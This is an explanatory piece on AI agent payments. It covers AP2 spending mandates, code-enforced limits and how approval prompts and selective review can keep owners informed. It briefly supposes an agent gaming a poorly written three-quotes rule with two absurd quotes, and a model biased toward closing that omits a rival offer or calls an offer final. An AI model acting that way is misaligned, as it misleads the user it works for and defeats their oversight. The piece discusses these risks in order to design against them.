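Payment companies are building coded limits into purchases by AI agents. In April 2026, Google gave one of the main standards, its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group, along with a new version that lets agents buy while the user is away, according to Nawrocki's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (2026). The FIDO Alliance (2026) plans to develop common standards from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for card payments, is also working on a way to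 show payment companies what a customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user can approve an exact purchase or approve a set of limits in advance. The signed record of this approval is called a mandate, and ordinary code, rather than a language model, must check each purchase against it. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the available limits, including the payment amount, a total budget for repeated payments, the permitted sellers and the dates.

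In the specification's example, the user authorises the agent to spend up to $200 at one shop within an hour, and the agent spends $199. If the same product cost $150 elsewhere, the user has overpaid by $49, but the purchase passes every check because none of the listed limits concerns the user's alternatives. AP2 allows developers to define new limits, so a developer could require the agent to collect three quotes. If that rule were carelessly written, an agent could satisfy it by collecting two absurdly high quotes and accepting the third.

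AP2 includes some protection against stale limits and double purchases. It recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task. After presenting one mandate, the agent must receive a rejection before it can present another.

The protocol sends the payment limits to the companies that handle the payment, and it gives the seller a separate mandate describing the purchase. But one company can play several roles, so a seller that processes its own payments could learn that the user's cap is $200. By then it would have set the price for that purchase, though it could charge more next time.

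### What the owner should see before approving

*Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that shoppers still want to make the final click themselves. In PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, is reported to believe that people need to gain confidence through use before they let agents pay for them. But people can become confident without good reason. Participants in *Project Deal* barely noticed when a weaker model got them worse prices.

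Bansal and colleagues recommend that people stay involved in high-stakes transactions, but how much this helps depends on what those people see. Suppose the owner gets a message asking whether to accept $11,850 from Buyer A. She remembers that her minimum was $11,400, thinks she is gaining $450, and says yes. A better message would also describe her alternatives.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
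| Full terms | $11,850, no repairs or extras, payment on collection |
| Best alternative | Buyer B's offer of $11,800, 90 per cent likely to go through, open until 6 p.m. |
| Current walk-away value | $11,760 |
| Gain over walking away | $90 |
| Progress of the talks | Buyer A started at $11,500 and has not called $11,850 final |
| Other possibilities | Two more buyers have not yet replied |
| If she says no | The agent will ask Buyer A for $12,100 |
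| The company's interest | It earns a fee only if the car sells |

She can see that the real gain is $90 and that there may be time to ask for more. Code should fill in these facts from its records, because a model biased towards closing might leave out Buyer B or describe the offer as final. The choices should also have neutral names, because a large green button marked "Complete the deal" could trigger the preference for agreement that Tuncel and colleagues measured.

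Approval takes time, and the buyer may not wait. If there is a one-in-five chance that Buyer A will leave before the owner answers, waiting costs her an average of $18 on a deal worth $90 to her, but $80 on a deal worth $400. She could therefore let the agent accept very good offers immediately and ask her only about those closer to her limit.

For a firm with many small contracts, reviewing every one can cost more than it saves. Suppose the firm loses $200 on each of 50 bad contracts out of 1,000, each review costs $10 of staff time, and reviewers correct half of the bad contracts they see. Reviewing all 1,000 costs $10,000 and recovers only $5,000. If code instead selects 100 doubtful contracts that include 40 of the bad ones, the reviews cost $1,000 and recover $4,000. The code could select contracts with unusual terms, contracts only slightly better than walking away, and contracts where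 the agent took the first offer before other suppliers had replied.
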